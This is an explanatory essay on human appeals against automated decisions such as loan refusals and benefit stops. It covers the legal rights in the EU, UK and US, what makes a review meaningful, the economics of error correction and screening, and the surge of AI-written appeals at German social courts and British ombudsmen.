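# Human appeals against automated decisions: costs, flooding and design

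## What is an appeal against an automated decision, and who pays for it?

An automated decision is one that software makes about a person, wholly or mainly on its own. Lenders use such software to refuse loans, welfare agencies to stop payments, and online platforms to remove posts and close accounts. An appeal is a request by the affected person to have the decision reviewed and, if it was wrong, changed. Laws and companies may also call it a dispute, objection, complaint or reconsideration. In a human review, a person with the authority and information to change the decision reconsiders it. The decision-maker is the company or public body whose system made the decision, even if it bought the software from someone else.

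*Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) uses Australian administrative law, under which people challenge government decisions, as a template for challenging algorithms. The steps run from notice and reasons, through internal and external review, to a remedy. Australia built that system for decisions by human officials, but the steps also fit an automated loan refusal reasonably well.

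### One refused loan, step by step

Suppose a woman in an EU country applies online for a €10,000 loan. The lender's software checks her credit file, finds a debt listed as unpaid and refuses her within seconds. She paid off the debt two years ago, but the credit bureau (a company that collects and sells records of people's borrowing) never updated its record. The refusal costs the lender almost nothing, which is a major reason lenders automate.

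Next comes notice. A template email is cheap too, but a good one also explains how to appeal, and many don't. The researcher Sarah Myers West surveyed 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed against a platform's decision. As Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, recount, those users often received no instructions for starting an appeal. (Both people and software moderated content on those platforms.)

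The applicant also needs to know the reasons for the decision. If the email gives only "insufficient creditworthiness", the applicant can't know that an old debt led to the refusal. The Dutch data protection authority consulted in 2026 on draft guidance that would require two explanations, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. A general, public explanation would cover the system's logic and the weight of each factor. A personal one, available on request, would connect the individual's own data to the outcome. The lender pays for the general explanation once, while most of the cost of personal explanations is in building a system that can produce them.

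She then has to do the work of appealing, which means finding proof of the repayment, working out where to send it and writing a letter. This might take an evening. Appealing against a benefit decision is often harder. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024), a set of recommendations on US government systems, describes confusing procedures, burdensome paperwork and time away from work or from caring for relatives. Many claimants can't afford a lawyer, and free legal services have limited capacity. Some people use a representative, a firm or adviser that files appeals for others, often for a share of what it wins.

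Human review is the expensive step for the lender. A loan officer reads the letter, checks the proof, perhaps contacts the credit bureau, and decides. That might take an hour, whereas the original decision took no staff time.

If the officer agrees with her, the lender makes a new decision that leaves out the stale debt. The lender gains a customer, which may cover the cost of the review, whereas a welfare agency that restores a payment earns no such revenue. The applicant has waited for weeks and may have borrowed elsewhere at a worse rate, and normally nobody compensates her for that. The bureau's record also stays wrong until somebody gets it corrected, so the next lender may refuse her too.

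If the officer upholds the refusal, the applicant may be able to go to an ombudsman, a regulator or a court, where taxpayers or the industry pay much of the cost. These outside reviewers have different powers. In Australia, a body that reviews the merits can make a new decision, while a court can only find the process unlawful and order the original decision-maker to decide again.

If the debt had been real, she would have needed what computer scientists call recourse instead of an appeal. Recourse is advice on what to change, such as paying the debt, so that the software approves her next time. It is based on the assumption that the refusal was correct.

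### Why a high overturn rate does not measure the error rate

Decision-makers often publish how many appeals succeed, and it is tempting to read that figure as a measure of how good the system is. It isn't one. Three rates need to stay apart:

- The error rate is the share of all decisions that are wrong, whether or not anyone appeals.
- The appeal rate is the share of adverse decisions that people appeal against.
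- The overturn rate is the share of reviewed appeals in which the reviewer changes the decision.

This example uses two invented lenders. To keep the sums simple, we assume that every approval is correct, that the lenders review every appeal and that the reviewers never make a mistake.

| | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Refusals | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Wrong refusals | 200 | 400 |
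| **Error rate** | **2%** | **4%** |
| Appeals | 100 | 1,000 |
| **Appeal rate** | **5%** | **50%** |
| Appeals that succeed | 60 | 300 |
| **Overturn rate** | **60%** | **30%** |
| Wrong refusals never corrected | 140 | 100 |

Lender A has the higher overturn rate, at 60%, but the lower error rate. Nine in ten of its refusals are right, though a reader who saw only the overturn rate might think most were wrong. Lender B makes twice as many mistakes but corrects three quarters of them, while Lender A corrects less than a third of its own.

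The reason is that people who appeal are not a random sample. Write *e* for the share of refusals that are wrong, *w* for the share of wrongly refused people who appeal, and *r* for the share of rightly refused people who appeal. Then

overturn rate = *ew* / (*ew* + (1 − *e*)*r*).

At Lender A, *e* is 10%, *w* is 30% and *r* is about 2%. If appealing becomes easier and *r* rises faster than *w*, the overturn rate falls even though the software is as accurate as before. Real reviewers make the overturn rate a still less reliable measure of the software's errors, because one who upholds every refusal produces a rate of zero, however often the software is wrong.

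To learn *e*, somebody has to do a random audit, which means reviewing a random sample of all decisions, appealed or not. Landau and colleagues advise agencies to watch the number of challenges, since a high rate "may suggest flaws in the system". The "may" is warranted because Lender B's 50% could reflect bad software or just a convenient appeal form.

Some errors are also hard for any reviewer to see. A reviewer can check a factual mistake, such as an outdated debt record, but a system that works on probabilities will get some cases wrong even when all its data are correct. An applicant who would have repaid a loan despite a poor profile has no document to prove it.

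### Which laws give a right to human review in December 2026

The broadest right is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made by software alone that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the decision-maker must offer at least human intervention, a chance for the person to give their point of view, and a way to contest the decision. These are free unless the decision-maker can show that a request is manifestly unfounded or excessive, in which case it may charge a reasonable fee or refuse.

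That text is still in force, but a change is under discussion. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would recast Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. A May draft from the Council of the EU (2026), where the member states negotiate, restored the wording of a right and kept human intervention. It would treat a request as excessive if the decision-maker can demonstrate abusive intent, but repeated requests would not automatically count as excessive. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states settled their position in October 2026, but that talks have to wait until the European Parliament agrees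 on its own. Rudl (2026) gives February 2027 as the expected date in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*.

On 5 February 2026, the UK replaced its version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a shift from a general prohibition to a more permissive framework built on safeguards. The law firm Littler notes that the restriction now covers only significant decisions that use special category data, such as data about health or ethnicity. For other significant decisions made by software alone, the organisation must inform people, let them make representations, provide human intervention and let them contest the outcome. Because the law now bars fewer decisions in advance, people in the UK depend more on appeals for protection.

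The most useful law for the woman with the stale debt is the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026 through national laws. If a lender's assessment of creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask for human intervention, which includes an explanation and a review of both the assessment and the decision. The GDPR's right to human intervention covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but a lender can't avoid the directive by having an employee click a button at the end. The EU's Court of Justice had already made the GDPR harder to avoid this way in December 2023, when it ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

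Users of online platforms have a separate route. Under Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act, all but the smallest platforms must take complaints about removals and suspensions free of charge for at least six months after the decision. Qualified staff must supervise the outcome, and the platform may not decide the complaint by automated means alone. (How much of the work software may do short of that is a question of triage.)

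The United States has no general equivalent. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a refused borrower can dispute an error in a credit file, and the credit bureau must investigate free of charge, normally within 30 days. The dispute can correct the file but does not oblige the lender to reconsider the loan, and the act does not require a human to investigate.

Welfare claimants have some of the oldest and strongest appeal rights, mostly developed for decisions by human officials. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer a hearing before it cuts off welfare payments. In the UK, a claimant usually asks the department to reconsider first and can then appeal to an independent tribunal without paying a fee.

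California has tried something different. Its privacy rules on automated decision-making took effect in January 2026, but businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They must let consumers opt out of automated decisions on matters such as housing, jobs and lending. For many such decisions, a business need not offer the opt-out if it offers an appeal to a human who knows how to interpret the software's output and has the authority to overturn the decision. A firm can therefore compare the cost of handling some people by hand from the start with the cost of reviewing those who complain. (Many loans will fall outside the rules, because the state's privacy law exempts much of the data that federal financial privacy law already covers.)

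### What makes a review more than a formality

These rights are worth little if the reviewer just glances at the screen and confirms what the software produced. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, gives the most detailed account of how meaningful review differs from this in its consultation draft *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). The draft deals mainly with people who check an algorithm's output before a decision goes out, but the authority considers its criteria relevant to reviews after the decision too. Four of the criteria matter most for appeals.

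Authority means that the reviewer may overrule the software and in practice does so when necessary. In one example from the draft, a manager sees at once that a performance alert concerns the wrong employee, but has never been told how to change anything in the system. A reviewer who expects punishment for a wrong override will also tend to leave the decision alone. Orders from above have the same effect, as when an insurer's intermediary tells its staff not to find for policyholders too often.

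Information means access to all the relevant facts, including those the software never had. A misplaced comma can turn an ordinary sum into a sign of fraud, and a person who sees the original document will spot it. A reviewer who sees only the inputs and the score can do little more than repeat the calculation. The order matters too, because someone who reads "high risk" first tends to judge the rest of the file in that light.

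A competent reviewer understands both the subject and the software. The loan officer should be able to decide the application without the algorithm, and should also know roughly how the algorithm reaches its results. If no one person has both kinds of knowledge, the Dutch authority suggests using a team.

Reviewers also need time. The authority sets no minimum, because cases range from parking fines to disability claims, but it warns against daily targets and cites research on content moderators who had only a few seconds for each item.

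Organisations are unreliable judges of their own reviews. When the UK's data protection regulator looked at recruitment, many employers said their tools only supported human decisions. According to Inside Privacy, the regulator's evidence suggested that humans often had no meaningful involvement.

Time is also the first criterion that reviews fail to meet when appeals increase. If the figures for the invented lenders cover one year, each lender refuses 2,000 applicants in that year. A proper review takes two hours, and each lender hired one reviewer, who works 1,600 hours a year, before it knew how many applicants would appeal. Each lender's review capacity, the number of appeals the available reviewers can decide in a given time, is therefore 800 a year. Lender A can easily handle its 100 appeals, but Lender B is already falling behind with 1,000. All 2,000 refused applicants at each lender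 are entitled to appeal. If they all did, the reviewer could give each of them 48 minutes, or give 800 of them two hours and leave 1,200 waiting.

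## When is a human review worth its cost?

Lender B's one reviewer has time for 800 proper reviews a year and receives 1,000 appeals. Whether the lender should hire a second reviewer depends on what the extra reviews would achieve. Economists have studied this problem since the 1990s, mostly as it arises in courts. Their models need some adjustment for automated decisions, but the basic arithmetic still applies.

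### Who appeals, and which appeals deserve a review

Take the person first. She appeals when

*pB* > *c*,

where *p* is her chance of success, *B* is what success would be worth to her and *c* is the cost of appealing, including time and worry as well as money. Suppose an online marketplace's software closes a seller's account by mistake, and getting it back would be worth £500 to her. If she puts her chances at 60%, an appeal is worth £300. She'll give up an evening for that, but she won't pay a solicitor £400.

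Few people make this calculation explicitly, and stigma or dread of paperwork can easily outweigh it. It predicts the behavior of large groups better than that of individuals. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) uses the same reasoning to predict that governments will receive more requests as AI makes them easier to submit.

The chance of success, *p*, depends on the reviewer as well as the case. In England, independent panels hear appeals from families whose child didn't get into a chosen school. *School Choice with Appeals* (Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Ortega, 2026) reports that success rates for secondary school appeals in 2024/25 ranged from zero in some local authorities to 95% in Sunderland, where panels upheld 39 of 41.

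The review itself costs *k*. It does good when the reviewer puts a wrong decision right, and harm when the reviewer reverses a decision that was right all along. It is worth doing when

*qsV* − (1 − *q*)*fH* > *k*.

- *q* is the share of appeals that contest a wrong decision.
- *s* is the chance that the reviewer overturns a wrong decision, and *f* is the chance that the reviewer overturns a right one.
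- *V* is the value of correcting a wrong decision, and *H* is the harm of reversing a right one, for example by lending to somebody who can't repay or restoring a scam advert.

An appeal is often worth making for the person but not worth its total cost. *On the Design of the Appeals Process* (Shavell, 2010) shows why with a hypothetical court case. An appeal costs $100,000, of which the appellant pays $40,000 and the other side and the court pay the rest. A reversal is worth $250,000. The appellant will therefore appeal whenever the chance of winning is above 16% ($40,000/$250,000), but society benefits only when it is above 40% ($100,000/$250,000). Appeals with a chance between those two figures waste money overall. The gap is usually wider with automated decisions, because the person spends only an evening on the appeal, or a few minutes with AI's help, while the decision-maker pays for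 the whole review.

*V* can also exceed *B*. Shavell notes that a reversal may clarify the law or prompt trial judges to decide better, which helps future litigants but not the appellant. This matters more with software. A reviewer who finds that a system misreads one date format has found a mistake that may affect thousands of people, most of whom never appealed. *V* is then far larger than *B*, and too few people appeal.

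### A million decisions

Suppose a company's software makes a million adverse decisions in a year, and 50,000 of them are wrong. A review costs £20. Reviewers overturn 90% of the wrong decisions they see and 5% of the right ones. At first, appealing takes some effort, so 20% of people with wrong decisions appeal and 1% of people with right ones. Then appealing becomes easy, and the figures rise to 60% and 20%. The last column of the table shows what happens if the company doesn't hire more reviewers and the existing ones pick appeals at random.

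| | Appealing takes effort | Appealing is cheap, company reviews everything | Appealing is cheap, capacity stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals from wronged people | 10,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Appeals from everyone else | 9,500 | 190,000 | 190,000 |
| **All appeals** | **19,500** | **220,000** | **220,000** |
| Reviews | 19,500 | 220,000 | 19,500 |
| Share of appeals against wrong decisions (*q*) | 51% | 14% | 14% |
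| **Errors corrected** | **9,000** | **27,000** | **about 2,400** |
| Right decisions overturned | 475 | 9,500 | about 840 |
| Cost of reviews | £390,000 | £4.4 million | £390,000 |
| **Cost per corrected error** | **£43** | **£163** | **£163** |

The fall in *q* explains most of the table. The software makes 19 right decisions for every wrong one. At first, people who were wronged are 20 times as likely to appeal as everyone else, so about half of appeals are justified. Once appealing becomes easy, they are only three times as likely to appeal, and the justified share falls to one in seven. The overturn rate drops from 49% to 17% even though the software hasn't changed.

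Three times as many people get a wrong decision corrected in the middle column as in the first. The average cost of £163 per correction understates the cost of the change, because it includes the 9,000 corrections that the company was already making cheaply. The 18,000 extra corrections cost £4.01 million, or about £223 each. The extra reviews also wrongly reverse about 9,000 more decisions. If each of those reversals does £100 of harm, the extra reviews pay for themselves only when a correction is worth more than about £273. Restoring a deleted holiday photo probably isn't worth that much, but restoring three months of disability benefit certainly is.

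The result in the last column is bad whatever a correction is worth. The company spends as much as it did at the start but corrects only about a quarter as many errors. A wrongly refused person who appeals now has about an 8% chance of getting the decision changed, down from 90%, because the reviewers reach only one appeal in eleven. If they instead worked through the appeals in order of arrival, a single year's appeals would take them more than eleven years. The congestion may not clear on its own. A rightly refused person's chance of success has also fallen, to less than half a percent, but with £500 at stake that chance is still worth about £2, which is more than the few pennies it costs to send an appeal.

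So a flood, a rise in appeals that strains review capacity, can triple the number of corrections or cut it by three quarters. Which of these happens depends on how many reviews the company can do and how it picks them. Among the 220,000 appeals are 30,000 sound ones, three times as many as before. If the reviewers could choose a batch in which half the appeals were sound, they would be back to about 9,000 corrections without any new staff. A perfect choice would give them 17,550. (How close real triage comes to this is an empirical matter.)

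Shavell's 2010 article describes a related way to save on expensive reviews, which is to start with a cheap preliminary one. In the court example, judges spend $20,000 to find out whether the chance of reversal is 90% or 10%, and they hold the full $100,000 appeal only if it is 90%. When the initial chance of reversal is 50%, going straight to the full hearing brings an average net gain of $25,000. Starting with the preliminary review raises that to $42,500, because the court drops half of these cases before the full hearing. If the initial chance is below 23%, even the preliminary review costs more than its expected benefit. Above 69%, the preliminary review is a waste because the court will probably hold the full hearing anyway.

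Shavell would let appellants choose between a full appeal and a cheaper one, because they know their own chances of winning and would often choose the cheaper one to save money. This depends on a full appeal costing them something, and a person whose AI assistant files either kind for free has no reason to avoid the full appeal.

### What the appellant knows

Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, argues that spending on appeals can be better than spending the same money on more accurate first decisions, because disappointed litigants have information that nobody else has. More careful trials cost extra in every case, whereas an appeals court hears only the cases that somebody contests. If litigants roughly know when a court has wronged them, the contested cases will be the ones with mistakes.

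If the invented company's reviewers picked decisions at random from the whole million, they would find one error in every 20 files, and each correction would cost about £444. In the first column of the table, each correction costs £43, about a tenth as much, and the whole saving comes from what the appellants know.

*Reply to a Comment* (Shavell, 1996) gives the condition for perfect sorting, where only wronged people appeal. Appealing must cost less than it is worth to a wronged person and more than it is worth to someone whose decision was right. With £500 at stake and the reviewer from the example, an appeal is worth £450 to the first and £25 to the second. If appealing takes £60 worth of effort, only wronged people appeal. If AI cuts the cost to £2, everybody appeals, and a £50 fee would restore the sorting. If a complicated process raises the cost to £600, nobody appeals, and a £200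 subsidy would lead only wronged people to appeal. Real sorting is much rougher, since people differ in what an appeal costs them and are often unsure whether they have a case.

Schwartz (1995), in *A Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"*, doubted that the sorting could last even in theory. If only wronged litigants appealed and judges knew it, a sensible judge would grant every appeal unread. Once litigants learned this, everyone would appeal and the sorting would collapse. Shavell had suggested a rule that forbids judges to treat the mere fact of an appeal as evidence, but Schwartz replied that a rational judge would have no reason to follow it. Shavell answered that real judges do follow it, and that the civil procedure teachers who advised on the point agreed it would be unseemly for a judge to cite the fact of an appeal as a reason.

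Company reviewers work under weaker rules than judges, and when appeals flood in, they face the opposite temptation, which is to reject appeals unread. When six appeals in seven have no merit, a hurried reviewer who rejects them all will be right about 86% of the time.

Schwartz also thought that sound and unsound appeals cost about the same to bring, except that a lawyer has to work harder to argue a bad one. Language models can write a plausible letter for anybody, which removes much of that difference.

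Shavell's 1995 case for appeals over better first decisions is also weaker when the decisions are automated. More careful judges cost more in every trial, but a software company pays for a bug fix once and applies it to the next million decisions at almost no extra cost. If £390,000 of engineering would prevent more than 9,000 errors a year, it is a better use of the money than appeals, which are then most useful for helping engineers find bugs.

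The other is opacity. The woman with the stale debt knew she had paid it off, which is the private information that Shavell's argument depends on. But unless the refusal email mentions the debt, she can judge her case no better than an applicant who was correctly refused. If nobody could tell whether their own decision was wrong, wronged people would appeal at the same rate as everyone else. *q* would fall to the error rate of 5%, and each correction would cost £444, the same as in a random audit. Giving reasons therefore saves the decision-maker money on reviews as well as helping the applicant. It helps less with errors that nobody can see, such as the refusal of an applicant who would have repaid despite a poor profile.

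### Burdens as a filter

If a cost of £60 sorts appeals well and a cost of £2 doesn't, a decision-maker might want to keep appealing a little difficult. The classic argument for doing this on purpose comes from welfare policy. In *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982) discuss how a government that can't see who is in need can still direct benefits to them. One of their answers is an "ordeal", a burden that does nobody any direct good. Suppose a benefit is worth 100 units of wellbeing to one person and 10 to another. An ordeal that lowers a claimant's wellbeing by 11 units will put off the second person and leave the first 89 units better off. They suggest that the tedious procedures of many welfare programmes may work like this.

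This is a form of screening, which means imposing a burden or condition that people with strong cases accept more readily than people with weak ones. In Nichols and Zeckhauser's model, honest claimants receive a larger benefit in return for the burden, because the government can afford to pay more when fewer impostors apply. A burden on appeals could similarly give wronged people a longer and more careful review, provided that the decision-maker spends the savings on reviews.

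They conclude that the restriction must burden impostors substantially more than the people the programme is for. A requirement to do menial work might meet this condition, because somebody with an undeclared job gives up much more to do it than a person with no other options. Paperwork often fails it. Suppose that software wrongly stops a £100 payment to a single mother. Her appeal has a 90% chance of success, which makes it worth £90, but she would need £100 of childcare to get the forms done, so she gives up. A man whom the software has correctly refused £4,000 has a 5% chance, which makes his appeal worth £200. The forms take up a free evening that he values at £30, so he appeals. The paperwork has screened out the strong case and kept the weak one, because the decision to appeal depended heavily on how much money was at stake and how much free time each person had.

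Ordeals also waste appellants' time, which the earlier table leaves out. A fee moves money from one party to another, but the time an ordeal takes is lost to everyone. If each of the 19,500 original appeals took £30 of somebody's time, the appellants together spent £585,000, or 1.5 times what the company spent on reviewing. With their time included, each correction in the first column cost £108. In the middle column, where an appeal might take £1 of effort, the full cost is £171. On these figures, easier appeals still cost more per correction, but the difference is much smaller than when only the company's spending is counted.

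### What changes before anyone appeals

The benefits discussed so far come only from reviews that change a decision. *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (Shavell, 2006) shows how a right of appeal can improve decisions even if nobody uses it. Suppose the law entitles a claimant to £300, an official would prefer to pay £200, and appealing costs the claimant the equivalent of £40. If the official pays £200, the claimant will appeal and win, and the official will be reprimanded. So the official pays £260, the lowest amount that the claimant won't contest. The threat of an appeal has added £60 to the award without anyone having to pay for an appeal. If appealing cost only £10, the official would pay £290.

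In this simple version, free appeals are ideal because nobody ever has to bring one. But if the official can't predict who will appeal, some appeals take place and use up resources. Shavell shows that the appeals process may then cost more than it is worth.

Shavell compares appeals with random monitoring, in which an inspector checks a sample of decisions. The inspector costs money even if every decision is correct. Appeals are cheaper because they amount to "monitoring from below by an informed party", but they are less effective where only one side can appeal. His example is the US Social Security Administration, where claimants contest benefit awards that are too low but nobody contests one that is too high. Similarly, no borrower complains about a loan that the software should have refused. A lender that wants to find those mistakes has to wait for defaults or pay for a random audit.

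Shavell's model also treats the cost of appealing as given, which fits automated decisions badly because the lender designs its own appeal form. In the example, an official who could raise the cost of appealing from £40 to £100 would be free to pay the £200 he had wanted to pay. A decision-maker that dislikes losing appeals can therefore either improve its decisions or make its forms worse, and making the forms worse is often cheaper.

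The school-choice study has experimental evidence that the prospect of an appeal also changes what applicants do. Under a method called Immediate Acceptance, schools fill their places first with the children who listed them first, and those admissions are final. A family that lists a popular school first and misses out may find its second choice already full, so cautious families hide their real preference. A right of appeal makes it less risky to rank schools honestly. On one English admissions forum, somebody advised a parent to rank an ambitious school above a safe one so that she could appeal if it refused her child.

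Cerrone and colleagues tested this with 1,022 participants, who played families competing for places in small invented school markets. Under Immediate Acceptance, appeals raised the share of honest rankings from 28% to 39%. Participants also ended up at schools they liked better, and about 60% of that improvement came in the first assignment, before anyone had won an appeal. Under Deferred Acceptance, where admissions stay provisional until the end and honest ranking is always safe, appeals raised the honest share by only three or four percentage points.

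The effect is less certain than it looks from those figures. The researchers tested two kinds of appeal. In the strict version, an appeal succeeded only if the school had admitted a child with a weaker claim. In the looser version, appeals that didn't meet this condition still had a 10% chance of success. When the researchers compared averages for whole sessions, the more cautious test, honesty still rose under the looser version, but the rise under the strict version could have been due to chance. The stakes were also small, at no more than 75p a round. An algorithm made the first assignment, and fixed rules rather than a human reviewer decided the appeals. The result makes it plausible that a freelancer would be more willing to declare an irregular income if a person would review a refusal, but the experiment didn't test that.

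The same experiment is evidence against the assumption that people know when a decision has wronged them. Participants could see everyone's preferences and every school's priorities, and filing an appeal took only a short typing task. They still failed to file about three in ten appeals that were certain to succeed and would have paid them more. Under Deferred Acceptance with strict appeals, no appeal could succeed, but participants filed at least one in 67% of the rounds in which they had the chance. If people are this bad at judging when to appeal with nearly all the facts in front of them, borrowers who are refused in a one-line email are unlikely to do better.

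The looser appeals also gave a small example of *fH*, the harm from reversing correct decisions. When they followed Deferred Acceptance, they sometimes disrupted a sound assignment, leaving places empty and giving other children new grounds for complaint.

### The value of being heard

A rejected applicant may want a person to look at her case even if the answer will be the same. Psychologists have found that people judge a procedure to be fairer when they can have their say, even if it comes too late to affect the decision. *V* includes only the value of corrected errors, so it leaves this benefit out.

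In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) tried to separate the two motives. They asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between pairs of hypothetical hiring systems, eight times each. The systems varied at random in several ways, including whether a human would re-review a rejection and what share of qualified applicants the system wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%). If people want appeals only to fix mistakes, they should want them more when the error rate is higher.

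An appeal raised the chance that a participant would choose a system by about 16 percentage points, and this effect barely changed between the most and least accurate systems. The researchers had decided in advance to treat any change of less than five points as negligible, and the change for appeals would also have counted as negligible under a three-point limit. Participants cared even more about who made the initial decision. They valued having a human decide, with AI in a supporting role, about as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%.

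That fits the idea that people value a hearing for its own sake, but there are other possible explanations. Participants may have suspected that an error-prone system also handles appeals badly, in which case *s* falls as *q* rises and the two cancel out. Or they may have taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system was better than its stated error rate. The choices were also hypothetical, and the appeal was free and immediate.

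The participants were choosing before anyone had rejected them, so they valued having an appeal available. If that value is real, everyone who faces the system benefits, including the many who will never appeal. Wang and colleagues didn't put a price on this benefit, but even a small amount per person would add up. At 50p each, the million people in the earlier example would value the right to appeal at £500,000, more than the company's original bill for reviews. This is a reason to keep appeals open even when the average review doesn't pay for itself, but it helps much less in deciding how much to spend on each case.

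The result also gives decision-makers a bad incentive. Participants read only that human re-review was available, not how well it worked. A cynical company could offer a review that is only a formality, and applicants might like its system just as much until they needed the review.

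## What happens when AI makes appeals almost free to write?

According to an April 2026 opinion piece in Computer Weekly, appealing against a British council-tax band with an AI agent takes one click and costs about 12p. At that price, anyone with even a slim chance of a refund has a reason to appeal. Schmitz and colleagues looked for signs that this is already happening in an August 2026 study limited to government services. They counted requests of every kind, so the appeals have to be separated from the rest.

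### What the flooding study counted

The researchers define "agentic flooding" as an AI-caused surge in the volume or complexity of requests that substantially strains a service. They used a language model with web search to identify 2,288 services where this might be happening, across 12 countries and 13 areas of government. A researcher removed 78 of them by hand. For each of the rest, model calls alternated between gathering evidence and criticising it for up to five rounds, and then a researcher made the final decision. That left 84 cases in 11 countries.

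Each case had to meet three conditions:

- AI could plausibly make this particular request cheaper, for instance by writing a complaint that people can submit online.
- Official statements or other good sources show a change in demand that fits this explanation.
- The government body itself, or a reputable outside source, has publicly linked the change to AI.

The last condition excluded the most candidates. The dataset therefore omits any service that receives thousands of AI-written forms without anyone publicly reporting it, and could include one whose managers wrongly blame ChatGPT for a backlog. Officials made the link to AI in 58 cases, and only outsiders did in the other 26.

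The number of requests rose in 50 cases (60%), requests became longer or more complex in 76 (90%), and both happened in 42. In 87% of cases, a language model wrote legal-sounding text and a person submitted it by hand. The researchers found no clear sign yet of AI agents working through government websites on their own. The 90% may partly reflect which AI-written requests officials notice, since a rambling letter is easier to recognise as AI-written than a neatly completed form.

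Governments had responded in just over half of the cases. They added friction, such as fees or limits on access, in 14 cases and made small design changes in 13. They brought in their own AI tools in 21, mostly for a single step such as spotting fake medical certificates. The researchers didn't measure how well these responses worked. They expect friction to become the default because governments can add it quickly, whereas a proper redesign can take years.

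None of this shows that AI caused the increases, or how common they are. The researchers collected only positive cases, so they have no comparison group of services that were equally open to AI but saw no surge. Only 25 of the 84 cases have yearly volume data, and some of those volumes began rising before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. About a quarter of the cases are public consultations, information requests and similar channels, where people aren't contesting decisions about themselves.

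Direct evidence is easier to get where filings are public. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution* describes a study of 4.5 million US federal civil lawsuits, which found that cases filed without a lawyer had nearly doubled since ChatGPT became popular. One complaint in five now contains AI-generated text. But these are new lawsuits rather than appeals against earlier decisions.

### German benefit disputes

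The German cases are much closer to the subject. Someone who disagrees with a jobcentre's decision on basic income support first files an objection with the jobcentre, and can then sue in a social court. Anyone who can't wait for a judgment can also file an urgent application for a provisional court order. Human caseworkers make most of these decisions, but the appeals would look much the same if software had made them.

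Schmitz and colleagues write that some social courts largely blame AI for a 55% rise in caseload in 2025. Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026), the annual report of a court serving 2.3 million people, suggests that a rise of this size occurred in urgent applications, not in the whole caseload.

| Duisburg social court | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New lawsuits | 10,146 | 8,865 | 9,770 | +10% |
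| New urgent applications | 861 | 705 | 1,080 | +53% |
| **All new cases** | **11,007** | **9,570** | **10,850** | **+13%** |
| Judges (full-time equivalent) | 32.5 | 31.3 | 29.4 | −6% |

The court received fewer cases in 2025 than in 2021, and 2024 was an unusually quiet year to compare with. The court also had fewer judges. Even so, urgent applications began to rise sharply in the second half of 2025. Many of the applicants had no lawyer, and the court regularly found invented rulings in their letters. In basic income disputes, urgent applications rose by 45% while lawsuits rose by only 1%. Harsher decisions alone should have raised lawsuits by more than that. A likelier reason is that more people have found out about the urgent route, which takes under two months at Duisburg, against almost 14 for a lawsuit. AI isn't the only cause, though, as the court traces a group of mostly urgent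 disputes over nursery assistants to a regional authority's change of policy.

In 2026 the numbers grew much faster. *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut* (Sell, 2026) relays figures from two claimants' organisations and a lawyers' association for January to July. Objections to jobcentre decisions rose by 31%, lawsuits by about 19% and urgent court cases by 125% compared with the same months of 2025. For urgent cases at the social courts as a whole, *Sozialgerichte* (Walsroder Zeitung, 2026) reported a rise of 47% in November.

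The claimants' organisations say jobcentres have become harsher, and taz has reported on the hardship caused by the stricter scheme that replaced the basic income benefit. Sozialgericht Gelsenkirchen's *Pressemappe 2026* (2026) calls the use of AI "moderate" but clearly increasing, and finds little of it so far in pension cases. When members of the Bundestag asked about Germany's other courts, the federal government said it had no concrete findings on a current rise in AI-written filings. AI probably explains much of the jump in urgent applications, but nobody has measured its effect separately from that of the harsher decisions.

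### Complaints to British ombudsmen

An ombudsman reviews complaints for free, usually after the organisation concerned has had a chance to put things right. The most striking British figure is for the housing ombudsman, who deals mainly with social landlords. Complaints there rose from 2,600 in 2022 to just over 7,000 in 2025, according to *Агенти штучного інтелекту завалюють державні служби своїми запитами* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. Many housing complaints are about slow repairs, so only some are appeals in the sense used here.

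The Property Ombudsman, a separate scheme that covers estate and letting agents, received over 50% more complaints in the first half of 2026 than in the same period of 2024. *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes* (Loc, 2026) lists AI as one cause, alongside housing reform and greater awareness of rights. In Wales, the public services ombudsman now receives three times as many complaints as it did 20 years ago (Betteley, 2026, *Public services complaints in Wales reach record high*), but chatbots can't explain the early part of that rise.

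### Four causes that need different remedies

A rise in the number of appeals doesn't show who the new appellants are, and a remedy that suits one group of appellants can be useless or harmful for another.

Some of the new appellants are wronged people who would once have given up. The Duisburg court thinks people turn to AI because of language barriers and a shortage of specialist lawyers. Germany has 1,619 specialist lawyers in social law, compared with 11,314 in employment law, according to the parliamentary question about AI filings. A fee would make many of these people give up again, so handling their appeals requires more reviewers or fewer wrong decisions. Officials could make fewer wrong decisions, since their errors or omissions were decisive in 51% of successful objections to jobcentre decisions in 2025.

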